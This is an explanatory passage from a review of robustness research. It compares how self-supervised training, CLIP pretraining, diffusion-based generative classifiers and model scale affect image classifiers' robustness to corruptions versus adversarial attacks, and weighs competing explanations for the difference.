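Clean training objectives with no link to the brain can also test whether robustness to corruptions and robustness to attacks rise together. In *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019) gave a CIFAR-10 network a second task, identifying whether an otherwise unaltered image had been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. This encourages the network to attend to shape, because a zebra's stripes alone don't show which way up it is.

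Rotation prediction raised average accuracy on corrupted images from 72.3% to 76.9% and clean accuracy from 94.7% to 95.5%. If corrupted accuracy is proportional to clean accuracy, the clean gain accounts for about 1 of the 4.6 points. Accuracy rose by 11.6 points under Gaussian noise and by 8.9 under contrast changes, so rotation prediction avoided the trade-off between the two. Accuracy fell only under JPEG compression, and the loss was small.

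The attack results are less informative. Under PGD attacks of size 8/255, an ordinary network had 0% accuracy, an adversarially trained one 44.8%, and one trained on both adversarial examples and rotation prediction 50.4%. A gradient-free attack found no sign of gradient masking. But the comparison doesn't include a network trained on rotation prediction without adversarial examples, so it shows only that rotation prediction strengthens adversarial training.

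### Pretraining on images and text

CLIP learned from 400 million captioned images, and it loses unusually little accuracy on new kinds of photographs. On a re-collected version of the ImageNet test set, CLIP models lose about 6 percentage points of accuracy, while most ImageNet models lose 12. The captions seem to act as an extra signal that makes a network more robust, much as brain data might.

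In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) found that the variety of the training images, not the language in the captions, made CLIP models more robust than their ImageNet accuracy would predict. They recovered the original captions of 463,622 ImageNet photographs and trained one network on the captions and another on the ordinary labels. Both were about as robust as other ImageNet models of similar accuracy. In a second experiment, they trained a network on 15 million varied web images without a language model, using captions only to find class names by simple text matching. It was about as robust as a CLIP model trained on the same images.

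The same concern applies to brain data, because the mouse penalty also uses photographs from outside the classification set. The shuffled control used those photographs too, so the images alone can't explain why the real table did better than the shuffled one.

Fang and colleagues studied natural changes in photographs and left out synthetic corruptions and attacks. *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) compares models on 17 sets of altered pictures, including noisy, blurred and low-contrast ones. CLIP scored 71% when it averaged over 80 descriptions of each class, but only 55% with a single description, about the same as an ordinary ResNet-50 (56%). A vision transformer with 22 billion parameters, trained on 4 billion images, reached 80%, higher than people scored.

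### Generative classifiers

A generative classifier learns how probable the image is given each label and then uses Bayes' rule to choose a label, whereas an ordinary classifier learns the probability of each label given the image directly. Diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step, can be used as generative classifiers. The classifier adds noise to the test image, uses the model to remove it once for each class ("a photo of a dog", "a photo of a cat"), and picks the class that gives the most accurate reconstruction.

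Generative classifiers should rely less on shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the label only in the training data. An ordinary network can stop learning once a shortcut classifies most examples, but a generative one has to account for the whole image. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) trained both kinds from scratch and found that the generative ones did better on all five of their tests of changed data, none of which involved corruptions or attacks. In the Waterbirds test, where the background usually gives away the type of bird, accuracy on the hardest group was 79% for the generative classifier and 32% for the ordinary one.

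The evidence on corruptions is mixed. In *Score-Based Generative Classifiers*, Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues (2021) tested models closely related to diffusion models on CIFAR-10 and found them at best slightly more robust to corruptions than ordinary networks. Attacks still fooled them. Jaini and colleagues report 71% accuracy on their altered pictures for the diffusion model Imagen, but CLIP and large ordinary networks trained on large datasets do as well or better. The amount and variety of training data, rather than the generative objective, could explain Imagen's score.

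Diffusion models also train on corrupted data, since they learn to remove noise from images. As a partial test of the noise's role, Jaini and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on images with diffusion noise. It classified images by shape rather than texture 57% of the time, up from 21%, but its accuracy on the altered images rose by only one percentage point. The researchers suggest that denoising may favour low frequencies, which would fit Imagen's poor results on images that contain only fine detail.

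Some of these classifiers have high reported robustness to attacks. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (2023) describes one that adjusts the input to make it more probable before classifying it. It scored 75.67% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under attacks adapted to the defence, 4.77 percentage points above the best earlier adversarially trained networks. But such attacks are hard to carry out well, because the model is random and its full gradients take a lot of computation. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a re-evaluation that found that earlier estimates of the gains from diffusion models were too high.

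No future attack can undo a mathematical guarantee. In *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) certified more than 70% of CIFAR-10 images against every perturbation with an L2 norm below 0.5. This guarantee covers much less than the usual L∞ test, which allows perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 1.74. It also applies to a version of the classifier that adds Gaussian noise to its inputs, and that noise probably accounts for much of the protection.

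### Scale without adversarial training

Larger and better pretrained networks handle distorted images well, but they don't seem to resist strong attacks. In *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025) tested a vision transformer pretrained on a large version of ImageNet and then trained further on CIFAR-10. It classified 97.9% of clean images correctly and 0% under AutoAttack. It scored 44% under the one-step FGSM attack, so testing with only that weaker attack would have greatly overstated its robustness. A score of zero at one perturbation budget rules out robustness near the level of adversarial training, though pretraining may still slightly increase the minimum perturbation needed to fool the network.

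The same study trained small classifiers on the frozen internal features of a diffusion model. One was 56% accurate under AutoAttack but only 44% accurate under APGD. AutoAttack includes APGD and counts an image as misclassified if any of its attacks succeeds, so accuracy under AutoAttack should never be higher than under APGD. The 56% figure is therefore unreliable. The random noise that the model adds to each input may explain the discrepancy. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) describes this approach as heavily dependent on randomness and less robust than adversarial training. It adds that competitive models on RobustBench still rely on adversarial training.

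Language models also don't automatically become more robust as they get larger. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) trained models with between 7.6 million and about 12 billion parameters to classify text, then attacked them by adding a short string to each input. On film reviews, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Even the smallest model classified 98% of ordinary messages correctly, so differences in clean accuracy can't explain that result. On a task that compared the lengths of two words, size made no difference.

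Size did help when the models also trained on attacks, since larger models needed fewer adversarial examples to improve. Howe and colleagues didn't test ordinary damage such as spelling mistakes. Even their random attack differs from ordinary damage, because it keeps trying new strings until one works. So we can't tell from this study whether robustness to corruption is separate from robustness to attacks in language models, as it is in vision models.

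### Which explanations predict the split

The low-frequency explanation makes the most specific prediction, which is that noise and small attacks should become less harmful together while fog becomes more harmful. The mouse-trained network and Yin and colleagues' filtered networks broadly fit this pattern. Rotation prediction doesn't, because it improved accuracy both under noise and at low contrast. Preferring low frequencies therefore can't be the only way clean training protects against corruptions.

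The margin explanation also implies that robustness to attacks and to Gaussian noise should rise or fall together, since the same distance m determines the harm from both. It makes no prediction about fog, which can move an image far past the nearest boundary or parallel to it. Robustness to attacks and to weather can therefore differ under this explanation, but it doesn't predict which networks will do badly in fog.

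The same is true of separately learned features. In Min and Vidal's model with 100 subclasses, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 along every subclass direction would fool the averaging network on about one in six images, because it adds all 100 disturbances together. The separate-feature network would almost never be fooled, because its activation function shrinks each small disturbance before the network adds them. But a network can learn more features without suppressing weak responses to them. Such a network could recognise an object from the features that survive a corruption and still be easy to attack. This would fit the shortcut results and perhaps the rotation results, although neither study measured how its networks combined features.

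Representational geometry leads to different predictions depending on which geometric property matters. A smooth network should resist noise and attacks that change the image only slightly, but smoothness near the original image doesn't guarantee robustness to a large change such as heavy fog. Compact categories could help with fog if the network still represents a dog in fog as close to other dogs. The main evidence for this view comes from human brain scans and concerns attacks, so it doesn't yet show whether the geometry helps with corruptions.

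The pixel-similarity explanation seems to make a wrong prediction. Its similarity measure subtracts each image's mean and ignores its overall scale, so a paler or lower-contrast copy has a similarity of almost exactly 1 with the original, compared with about 0.93 for a moderately noisy copy. If networks became robust by treating images with similar pixels alike, brightness and contrast changes should be the easiest corruptions to withstand. But *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data* reports the largest gains on high-frequency corruptions, as with the mouse data. The penalty compares only different photographs, not a photograph and its altered copy, so the network may not have learned to treat all images with similar pixels alike. Comparing an early layer's responses to a photograph, a noisy copy and a low-contrast copy would show what it learned.
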